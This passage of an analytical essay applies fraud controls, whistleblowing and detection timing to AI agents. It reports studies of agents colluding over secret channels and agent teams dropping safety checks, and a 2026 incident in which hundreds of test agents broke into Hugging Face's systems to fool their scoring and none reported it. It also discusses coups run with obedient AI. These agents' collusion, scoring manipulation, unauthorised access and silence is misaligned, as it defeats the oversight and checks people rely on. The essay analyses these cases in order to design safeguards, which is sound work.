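The agents chose alike, often unanimously, and did worse as a result. An agent that predicted the others' choices would have seen that too few requests were going to B. The result counts against the idea that copies readily predict one another, although the agents did not know that they were all looking at the same number. But a payment fraud at the building firm only requires both copies to go along with it, not to divide up the work cleverly.

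Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, looked for collusion directly. They gave groups of agents cooperative tasks, such as allocating software jobs or transferring hospital patients, and gave two of the agents a secret channel. They then measured how much the pair's results improved relative to the other agents' results. In most experiments, every agent in a group ran on the same model.

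The pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models when the pair had no instruction to collude, and in 15 when it was instructed to maximise its joint reward.

The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If a secret channel made no difference, chance alone would produce a rise in about half the models, and 11 is barely more than half. The messages could also be innocent. In one example of unprompted behaviour, an agent told its partner which task it was taking and suggested that they avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another way to communicate. The second figure is hard to attribute to chance, but it shows agents following instructions.

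In the experiment, some agents planned in their messages to collude but mostly did not act on it, while others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious. A monitor that reads only messages would raise a false alarm about the first group and miss the second. The agents' access also mattered a great deal. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent controlling shared resources reliably got what they wanted, while pairs of ordinary department agents often failed.

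*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found that agents running on the same model often did not work well together when they served different people, which is evidence against the idea that copies naturally form a superorganism. In one of the paper's four environments, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent, and all the agents shared one overnight computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. Teams running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while a single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64 per cent. Teams that could not exchange messages achieved 7 per cent.

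When teams ran on Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. Agents running on some other companies' models cancelled or shrank their neighbours' jobs without consent several times in each run, though Opus 5 agents never did. In another environment, where personal assistants shared a food order or a booking, most teams overrode the one explicit request a user had made.

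There were exceptions. In a simulated clinic where agents could read shared patient notes, teams without direct messaging usually did as well as teams with it, and some did better. When each patient explained everything in one call, several models' teams came close to matching the single agent.

This is good evidence that running on the same model does not give agents a common purpose, at least when their users want different things, but it is weaker evidence that copies would fail to collude. Each agent in the computing task started with only its own user's request, so it had to find out about the other users' jobs and could not work out the best schedule just by considering what a copy would do. Bad coordination is also a poor safeguard because better instructions can fix it. Clinic teams overtook the single agent once they had firmer rules about booking urgent patients. Agents that shared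 a task also caused serious harm together in the Hugging Face incident of 2026.

### When more checkers mean less checking

A firm that worries about its second check could make things worse by adding a third and a fourth. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, explained why, using the example of guards at nuclear sites. More guards can introduce a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats all the protection at once. Guards may shirk, each assuming that someone else is watching. And people who feel well protected may take bigger risks. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that the same issues arise whenever someone decides how many people to assign to a critical task, because people affect each other's performance in a way that spare machine parts do not.

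Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system with a growing number of guards. In the simulation, common-mode error made the system backfire. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse, but overconfidence did not cause a backfire.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes something very similar to shirking in AI agents, even though they have no effort to save. The researchers asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in this task if the program misses it. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. One agent did the task alone, and then a team of a manager and eight programmers did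 it, all running on the same model.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't infer how a team will behave from testing one agent, or even from testing the same kind of team on a different job.

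The main cause on the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the assembled program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it, and some explained the problem away or left it to someone else. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The link was weaker on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned job is often sensible, because an agent that takes initiative everywhere is also dangerous.

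They tried a range of remedies, with these results on the sepsis task:

| Change to the team | Effect on the safety gap |
|---|---|
| Reviewers approve each programmer's work | Did not close it |
| Reviewers look specifically for safety problems | Did not close it |
| Every programmer is responsible for the safety of the whole | Did not close it |
| Group chat | Partly closed it for two models |
| Manager writes a safety document first | Helped modestly and inconsistently |
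| One programmer is safety lead and may change any file | Closed it for most models |
| Safety lead and safety document together | Closed it reliably |

The combination also worked best on the news task, though it only partly closed the gap for one model. A similar pairing of an ethics lead and a safety document was most effective when agents wrote consulting proposals. The study covered only Claude models, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

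The failure of ordinary review is a problem for the building firm, because its approving copy is this kind of reviewer. It looks at one payment at a time and may treat everything else as another agent's responsibility. A safety lead would be responsible for the whole process, from the order to the bank transfer. But if the lead could change anything, it would have the kind of power that separation of duties exists to prevent, and the hospital pairs in the collusion experiment show how useful such an agent would be to a dishonest partner. For payments, the firm could let the lead stop any transaction but not create or edit one.

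### Checkers on different models

Using another company's model as the approver is the obvious way to reduce the correlation between the two models' errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by one model, then compared pairs of reviews. Two fresh reviews by that same model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one such review plus one by a strong model from another company found 56.7 per cent.

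Two reviews by the other company's model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the second model being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Song could not verify the records of the same-model reviews, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios? (2026)* gives more support for diversity. It compared leading models from three companies as checkers of agents' work and found that their errors overlapped by only 16 per cent on research tasks and 21 per cent on coding tasks. The 60 per cent agreement that Kim and colleagues reported is how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both have failed, so it does not contradict these results. That figure matters for a vote among several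 answers, but an approving agent can only approve or reject a payment, so the firm needs to know how often both checks fail on the same one.

Using a checker from another company does not guarantee that it will make different errors, though. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when their makers and designs differ. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems (2026)* found the same pattern in simulated financial markets, where two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from one company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models (2026)* recommends measuring how models behave together, because the number of companies or model families can overstate how diverse a system is.

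A different model must also be able to tell correct work from incorrect work, because its independence is no help if it approves nearly everything. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA) (2026)*, ten models reviewed correct and incorrect code written by all ten. Seven accepted at least 77 per cent of the incorrect programs. The other three were stricter but rejected between 41 and 58 per cent of the correct ones.

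Of the checkers available, people may still differ most from the model. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off? (2026)* tested review agents on a collection of software bugs, half of which human reviewers had caught before the code went into use. The best agent found 71.9 per cent of the bugs, and the people and the agent together found 82.1 per cent. Independent checks with the same success rates would have found about 86 per cent, so the correlation between their misses is only about 0.17. The 50 per cent success rate for people comes from how the researchers assembled the collection, but the people and the agent clearly each caught many bugs that the other missed. A firm that can afford to have a person check some payments would gain more from that than from adding a third copy of the model.

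If the firm must use copies, it can at least make them work from different material. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages (2026)* had models translate the same requirements into formal specifications, either twice in one language or once in each of two deliberately different ones. With two languages, the share of wrong pairs that were wrong in the same way fell from 25 to 22 per cent on one set of tasks and from 10 to 6 per cent on another. These gains are small, and the building firm could probably do better by giving each copy different evidence. If both copies read the bank account number from the invoice, a good forgery can fool both. The approving copy should instead look up the supplier's account in a record that the entering copy cannot edit, and get the delivery details from the warehouse.

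Checking against separate records also makes it harder for one copy to talk another into a fraud. Nakamura and colleagues found that independently verifying agents' claims significantly reduced the spread of false information from colluding agents, and that auditing the agents' secret channel significantly reduced collusion. They left teams of mixed models for future work, so their results do not show whether another company's model would be less likely to collude than a copy.

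## Whistleblowers and the number of people a scheme needs

The forged invoice needed one dishonest clerk and at most one accomplice, but larger frauds need more people. Suppose the building firm is putting up a school and uses cheaper steel than the contract requires. The buyer who orders the steel has to know, and so do the engineer who checks it, the clerk who files the test certificates and the manager who signs them. Some of the workers who unload it will probably notice. Any of them might tell the city, which is paying for the school. Someone might refuse to sign, and the manager would have to find a replacement and explain why she needed one. Others might delay the work by asking for the order in writing or calling in sick on the day of the inspection.

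A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Many firms run hotlines for whistleblowers. The size of a firm's workforce is also a safeguard, though few firms would list it as one. A big scheme takes a lot of work, and until recently that work required many people, any of whom could report it.

### How the risk of exposure grows

Suppose n people take part in a scheme, each has the same probability q of reporting it, and nobody's decision affects anybody else's. Each person stays silent with probability 1 − q, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one reports is therefore

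1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 100 people each have a 2 per cent chance of reporting a scheme, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The scheme therefore has about an 87 per cent chance of coming out, even though each participant is very likely to keep quiet.

Now suppose that 100 copies of one model do the work and share the same disposition, so that either all of them would report this kind of fraud or none would. If there is a 2 per cent chance that they all would, the chance of exposure is also 2 per cent, and adding copies does not raise it.

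| Who takes part | 1 participant | 10 participants | 100 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, each with an independent 2% chance of reporting | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Copies with an even chance of being a model that never reports; otherwise each has an independent 4% chance | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| Copies that all report or all stay silent, with a 2% chance that they report | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Copies that all report or all stay silent, with a 98% chance that they report | 98% | 98% | 98% |

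The last row has the same perfect correlation as the row above, but here it works against the scheme, because exposure is nearly certain even when only one copy is involved. People offer no such protection against small schemes. Three people who each have a 2 per cent chance of exposing a scheme would do so only 6 per cent of the time.

The second row is included because a real model is unlikely to always report or never report. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same model with the same documents may report in one run and stay silent in the next. If it reports in 2 runs out of every 100, and the runs are independent, then 100 copies are as likely to expose the scheme as 100 people who each have the same 2% chance of reporting. The safeguard weakens when the copies share a reason for silence, such as an instruction that every copy receives.

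A firm can find out which row it is in by staging the same fraud for the model a thousand times and counting how often the model reports it, which it cannot do with a clerk. But a dishonest manager who can run the model privately can also test it, rewording her instructions until it stops objecting and only then starting the real scheme. With human staff, each attempt would mean telling another person her plan.

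### Grimes's estimate and its critics

The best-known attempt to put numbers on this comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to know whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret for decades. He assumed that each conspirator has a small, constant chance p of giving the secret away in any year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough to end the conspiracy. With N conspirators, the chance of exposure within t years is

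L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The leak formula above, applied to one year, gives φ. Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
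| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest rate so that his estimates would favour the conspirators. Even so, to keep the chance of exposure below 5 per cent, a conspiracy could include only about 2,500 people for five years, or 1,257 for ten. A moon-landing hoax known to all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95 per cent chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

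That last figure shows a flaw in the formula. Because φ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, the model takes at least three years to reach 95 per cent, even with a billion conspirators. If leaks arrived at a rate of p × N a year, the moon hoax would reach 95 per cent in 1.8 years. Grimes kept the same expression in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The flaw has little effect for a few thousand people, and for larger groups it makes secrets look easier to keep, so it does not undermine his conclusion.

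Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes more serious criticisms. Grimes took his leak rate only from conspiracies that were exposed, and nobody can list the ones that stayed secret. He also counted everyone in the institutions involved as a conspirator. Hagen thinks a faked moon landing might have needed only a few hundred people who knew the truth. At Grimes's leak rate, a conspiracy of 400 people would have had about an 8 per cent chance of exposure in 50 years.

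That calculation is a little unfair to Grimes, because he also counted whole institutions when he estimated the leak rate. If only 1 in 100 of the people he counted for PRISM knew about it, the true leak rate per person was about 100 times higher. The two errors cancel out if the same share of staff knew in both cases. But there is no reason to expect that, since organisers who want secrecy will tell as few people as they can.

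Hagen also takes up the philosopher M Dentith's point that the model is about conspirators who leak, while none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Edward Snowden discovered the surveillance programme, Frederic Whitehurst found misconduct by others in the FBI laboratory, and Peter Buxtun, a health official, learned about the syphilis study through his job. Hagen accepts that they were at least insiders. For the building firm, the relevant number therefore includes everyone close enough to notice the cheap steel. If agents replace the honest staff around a scheme, the firm loses witnesses, even if the schemers are still people.

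A leak also doesn't always end a conspiracy. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over about five years before the scandal became public, and the Tuskegee researchers had published their work in medical journals. The philosopher David Coady, whom Hagen cites, adds that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they succeed. For example, the building firm may need it only until the city pays.

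These objections largely undermine Grimes's precise figures but not the underlying arithmetic, in which exposure becomes much more likely as independent witnesses are added. People are not fully independent, however, because they share loyalties and fears and often wait to see what their colleagues do.

### Who exposes fraud

Fraud statistics support the idea that insiders help expose schemes. In the ACFE survey of 2026, tips uncovered 43 per cent of frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, customers 21 per cent and vendors 11 per cent. Multiplying 43 per cent by 55 per cent suggests that employees' tips uncovered roughly 24 per cent of all the frauds. Confessions uncovered only about 1 per cent, which fits Dentith's point that the people who expose a scheme are mostly not the ones running it.

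If a firm replaced all its employees with agents that never reported anything, it would lose the tips that lead to about a quarter of its fraud detections. Customers and vendors could still complain, and audits would catch some of the frauds later. The loss would be greater for schemes that nobody outside the firm can see.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds by large American companies, often against their own investors, that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases. Auditors exposed 10 per cent, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, exposed only 7 per cent. Journalists, industry regulators and others exposed the rest.

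In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Money seems to encourage employees to report despite these risks. American law gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers from people who defraud it, and such frauds are common in health care. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the health-care cases, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. Whether an AI agent reports wrongdoing depends instead on its training and instructions.

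Dyck, Morse and Zingales later partly answered Hagen's complaint that nobody can count the secrets that were kept. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to find new auditors and came under closer scrutiny, which exposed hidden frauds. The economists used this to estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds come out in normal times. Human whistleblowers are therefore valuable, but most corporate frauds apparently go undetected despite them.

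### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many AI agents took part in serious wrongdoing together, and investigators could read their reasoning. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack computer systems and launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. Over the next few days, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

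For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work, including their written reasoning. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

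Most agents joined the attack to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring system. They believed it would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI's system made no such check, so the agents didn't need the break-in even to cheat.

The schemers in this case had no trouble finding helpers. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in, most of them soon after finding the board. They asked for no payment. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their chances of completing their tasks, because the results might help the others. A few hesitated, and other agents pressed them to keep their word.

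Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom changed what they did. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it had decided the activity was malicious. Another kept attacking but held back from a step that could have disrupted Hugging Face's service. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. A single objection could stop a plan, at least when an agent had asked for permission.

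No agent told a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. If 1,200 people had each had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting, the expected number of reports would have been about 24. If the agents had decided independently, zero reports would be unlikely at a reporting rate much above 0.25 per cent. But their decisions were not independent, because they shared a model and read one another's messages.

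The agents' reasons for silence suggest that the number might have been different in another setting. Some thought that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to report, because they had no user to talk to and no reporting channel. A few took their concerns to the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority. None of them looked for a person to tell, so a reporting channel might not have been enough, but it would have removed one obstacle. The main model's training may also have contributed to their silence. OpenAI says it trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, so other models might behave differently.

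The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they had it searched and summarised by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Its summaries often reflected the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying but could not rule it out. The count of agents that considered reporting came from such a search, so it is less certain than the number of agents on the board.

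The agents didn't report the break-in, so OpenAI had to find out in other ways, which took nine days from when it began. The agents set up the message board on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. On 19 July, an automated alert warned OpenAI of suspicious activity in its own systems, and on 20 July its staff connected this with Hugging Face.

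People had missed earlier chances to act. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an earlier message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, another alert led staff to a test in which agents were communicating in the same way, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. It fixed the weakness they had used and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents at the time. As with Whitehurst's letters, the organisation received the warnings but did not act on them in time.

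### Do models report wrongdoing?

In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4, when told to take initiative and given the necessary tools, would sometimes email the police or the press about serious wrongdoing by its users. The software developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench, a test of how often models contact the government or the media. In the test, a model working for a drug company finds evidence that the company is hiding the dangers of a medicine. Reporting rates varied widely between models and rose when models were told to act boldly.

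WhistleBench, by Kushal Agrawal and colleagues, uses a wider range of staged misconduct. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that it counts any attempt to send information beyond the conversation without the user's instruction or approval, including a message to the firm's own compliance team. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues found wide differences between model families. Telling an agent to act morally made it much more likely to report. Giving it a more complex task, or more tools and a detailed procedure to follow, made it less likely to report.

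A payments agent in a real firm would usually have a detailed procedure and plenty of work, so it would probably report less often than an agent in a simple test. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were also busy with hard tasks. If a few words about morality in the instructions can raise the rate of reporting, a manager who writes the instructions can presumably lower it.

Both tests ask whether an agent will report misconduct by people. They give little evidence about whether it would report another copy of itself, which the building firm needs to know if its agents do most of the work. A firm could test this by having one agent discover that another is falsifying steel certificates, with a reporting channel available in only some runs.

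### The case against reporting by machines

A model that readily reports wrongdoing will also report innocent people. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing models automatically, and described trials in which models tried to expose plainly harmless conduct, such as a company putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. The models seemed to respond to how the story was told, with secretive managers and internal memos, rather than to whether anyone had been harmed.

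Even a very accurate model would make many false accusations if wrongdoing is rare. Suppose agents examine a million payments a year, of which 100 are fraudulent. They report 90 of the frauds and only 1 in every 1,000 of the honest payments. About 1,000 honest payments would then be reported, so roughly 92 per cent of the reports would accuse someone who did nothing wrong.

If ten employees separately report the same manager, an investigator has good reason to take them seriously. Reports from ten copies of a model should count for little more than one, because the copies' errors are correlated and all ten may have misread the same email. Someone who wanted to harm a rival could also plant a document for the agents to find.

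Slavkovik and colleagues raise further problems. People need to be able to trust an assistant with private information. In one example, a smart home detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room and has to decide whether to call the police. Slavkovik and colleagues favour very strong protection of privacy at home. A channel through which a machine can send out secrets is also a security weakness that an attacker might exploit. A European Union directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, but it is unclear whether this covers someone who builds or sets up a machine to do the reporting, or who is liable when the machine wrongly discloses something.

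Despite this, Slavkovik and colleagues think machines should be able to blow the whistle, provided an institution checks the reports. Under their proposal, a report goes first to the organisation's compliance staff, then to an independent auditor or a regulator if the staff fail to act or the matter is urgent. Investigators verify the claim before anyone acts on it, and the system conceals which agent made it. Slavkovik and colleagues use the term whistleblowing only for reports about the organisation that makes or deploys the agent, and would treat reports about users as exceptions to a duty of confidentiality.

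This arrangement makes sense for most firms, because a mistaken report to a compliance officer does much less damage than a mistaken email to the police. It is weakest against a scheme run from the top, because the compliance officer may answer to the person the report is about. For the school, the city could make a reporting channel to its own inspectors a condition of the contract.

### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

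An agent can also decline to take part without telling anyone. In government, such refusal may be a more important safeguard than whistleblowing. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, that anyone who wants to seize power illegally, or to keep it after losing an election, has so far needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. In August 1991, for example, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted Soviet coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need people who might refuse.

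A single report can expose a scheme, but a single refusal usually only leaves it one person short. Suppose a leader orders 100 officers to carry out illegal arrests, and the plan works if at least 80 obey. If each officer independently has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, the plan has about a 2 per cent chance of working. If the leader instead uses 100 copies of a model that either all obey or all refuse, with the same 30 per cent chance of refusal, the plan has a 70 per cent chance of working.

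Davidson and colleagues see three main dangers. Leaders could openly deploy AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public, and a small group could gain exclusive access to the most powerful models. They want AI developers and governments to agree on rules requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. They also propose that outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties, that several independent groups have access to the most capable systems, and that no one person controls a large share of a country's military AI. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues develop the idea that AI should obey the law, arguing that designers should make agents refuse illegal orders as a conscientious employee would.

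Human refusal may be a weaker safeguard than this argument needs. Soldiers and officials have carried out many unlawful orders, often because they feared punishment or believed what their superiors told them. An AI system that reliably refused such orders would be an improvement. The weakness of human refusal therefore supports the proposal to build such systems more than it supports doing nothing, since a system built simply to obey would be worse than the soldiers.

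A harder question is who decides what is lawful. In a real constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each claim that the law is on their side, and an army that acted on a model's reading of the constitution would give part of that decision to the company that trained the model. In a war, a mistaken refusal could also be disastrous, and an enemy might learn how to provoke one. These worries are a reason to limit refusal to clear cases, such as orders to fire on peaceful protesters, and to have courts and legislators approve the rules in advance. People would then decide the disputed cases, which helps only if enough of them remain in the chain of command to do so.

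Another difficulty is that a machine's refusal can be reversed. Dismissing unwilling soldiers and recruiting others takes time and attracts attention, but a leader who controls a model's training or instructions might remove its objections from every copy at once. The rule that agents must refuse unlawful orders therefore depends on a second rule about who may change them. A government could require several independent officials to approve any change to a military model, and buy its systems from more than one company, so that nobody could remove the capacity to refuse from all of them with a single update.

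## Detection that has to be faster than the harm

When nobody inside a firm reports a fraud, the thief keeps stealing until one of the firm's checks finds it. Most checks follow a schedule. The building firm's bookkeeper compares payments with the bank statement once a month, an outside auditor comes once a year, and a clerk who notices something odd on Friday evening tells the manager on Monday. These intervals limit losses only if the thief steals slowly, an assumption that policy manuals don't state.

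### The burglar and the guards

Engineers who protect buildings try to detect a burglar early enough for the police to stop him. Mary Lynn Garcia, who wrote a well-known textbook on the subject, said in an interview for *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013) that if the police take 20 minutes to arrive, the barriers have to hold a burglar for more than 20 minutes. A barrier without a sensor offers little protection, because nobody sets out to stop the burglar while he is breaking through it.

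According to training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, the US nuclear weapons laboratory where Garcia worked, the guards must respond in less time than the intruder still needs after the first alarm. Aragon (2013), in *Physical Protection System Design*, calls this the principle of timely detection.

Suppose a thief needs one minute to cut a fence, four to force a door and ten to open a safe, and the guards need eight minutes to arrive. An alarm that sounds when the door gives way leaves ten minutes, so the guards get there in time, but one that sounds when the safe opens is too late. The door is the critical detection point, the last place on the route where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time. If the thief has tools that open the safe in two minutes, even an alarm at the first touch of the fence leaves only seven minutes, so the guards arrive too late wherever the sensors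 are.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010) illustrates three reasons guards can arrive too late to stop an intruder: late detection, too little delay and slow response. A faster intruder shortens the delay. The owner can then strengthen the safe, move the guards closer or, as Garcia suggests for small shops, take the money out of the till at night.

The security writer Winn Schwartau applied the same idea to computer networks in 1999. A system is secure if

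P > D + R

where P is the time for which its protection holds, D the time to detect an attack and R the time to react. Subtracting D from both sides gives Sandia's principle. But Schwartau thought nobody could measure P for a network, since new flaws appear daily and staff often install security products wrongly. He therefore set it to zero and called D + R the exposure time, during which an intruder can do as he likes.

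In his example, software detects an attack in 10 seconds. It then takes two minutes to notify someone on duty, five for that person to reach a computer and two to fix the problem, for a total of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. People account for all but the first 10 seconds, so a faster detector alone would save less than 10 seconds.

Schwartau used to ask audiences how much damage an intruder could do in that time. For a steady harm such as theft, the answer is roughly

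loss = rate of harm × (D + R)

If an agent steals a thousand times faster than a clerk, the firm has to detect the theft and react a thousand times faster to keep its losses the same.

### Twelve months to find a thief

The typical fraud in the ACFE survey of 2026 lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The duration varied with the method of detection.

| How the fraud came to light | Median duration |
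|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 months |
| Account reconciliation | 8 months |
| Tip, internal audit or management review | 12 months |
| External audit | 18 months |
| Notification by the police | 24 months |

Active monitoring seems to help, although it may simply catch the more conspicuous frauds, and six months is still a long time. Firms usually compare their own records with the bank's (reconciliation) once a month, yet the frauds this uncovered had typically run for eight months. If those firms did reconcile monthly, and each check had the same chance of catching the fraud, that chance was only about 8 per cent. D is therefore often much longer than the interval between checks.

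Firms survive this because human thieves steal slowly. A typical fraud cost $9,400 a month, while a typical billing fraud, which would include the building firm's false invoices, cost $6,400. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds discovered within six months and $1.115 million for those that lasted more than five years.

Faster theft was not detected sooner. Groups of three or more stole about $27,000 a month and lone thieves about $4,600, but the median duration was 12 months for both. Groups may be better at hiding their thefts, so this doesn't prove that speed has no effect on detection, but it gives a company little reason to expect to catch faster thieves sooner.

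Outside supervision is often even slower. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that intermittent oversight leaves regulators without suitable tools to monitor agents and intervene when necessary.

Office hours cause a similar delay. Schwartau mentions cases in which notifying the right person took as long as 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. When the analyst firm Gartner complained that intrusion detection products required someone to watch them around the clock, Schneier (2003) replied in *The Speed of Security* that the threat existed whether or not a firm installed the product, and that the industry should find a cheap way to monitor it. He also thought automatic software could not do this without human intelligence. A firm could now have an AI agent keep watch overnight, but it would still need to decide what the agent may shut down without asking a person first.

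Criminals have already made it more dangerous to leave a minor alert until morning, because that alert may now be the only warning. Some groups specialise in breaking into a network and then pass their access to a second group that does the damage. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026). It fell because the groups, which used to trade through underground markets, now work together more closely.

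Other intruders still benefit from moving slowly. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers.

### A written cap for an unwritten one

Suppose someone at the building firm makes ten false $500 payments a day, and the bookkeeper catches them at the end of the month. Over 30 days, the firm loses $150,000. An agent making ten such payments a minute, around the clock, would make 432,000 in the same month, totaling $216 million. That is far more than the firm would have in the bank, so its account would be empty within days.

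| False payments of $500 | Cap on spending | Time until someone stops them | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten a day | None | 30 days | $150,000 |
| Ten a minute | None | 30 days | $216 million |
| Ten a minute | None | A weekend (64 hours) | $19.2 million |
| Ten a minute | None | 30 minutes | $150,000 |
| Ten a minute | $5,000 a day | 30 days | $150,000 |
| Ten a minute | $5,000 a day | 1 day | $5,000 |

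To bring the loss back down to $150,000 through faster detection alone, the firm would have to detect and stop the agent within half an hour, at any time of day or night. A cap of $5,000 a day would limit the loss to the same amount with the old monthly check. The firm always had an unwritten cap of about this size, because a clerk can only forge, type and explain away so many invoices in a day. The agent has no such limit, so the firm has to set one explicitly.

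A cap also blocks legitimate payments, since one delivery of steel can cost $100,000. The firm could apply the cap only to suppliers it has not paid before and have a person approve any payment that would exceed it. The cap should cover the firm's total spending on such suppliers, because a separate cap for each account does little if the firm's agents can open more accounts. The payment system, rather than the agent's instructions, has to enforce the cap.

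### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that ran for about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC's order against the firm, describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had updated the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician forgot to install the update on one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work. The eighth server still had old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had once counted the shares traded for each order so that it could stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter and did not test the old code again. When the market opened, the server began filling 212 small customer orders and kept trading after they were complete.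 It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own.

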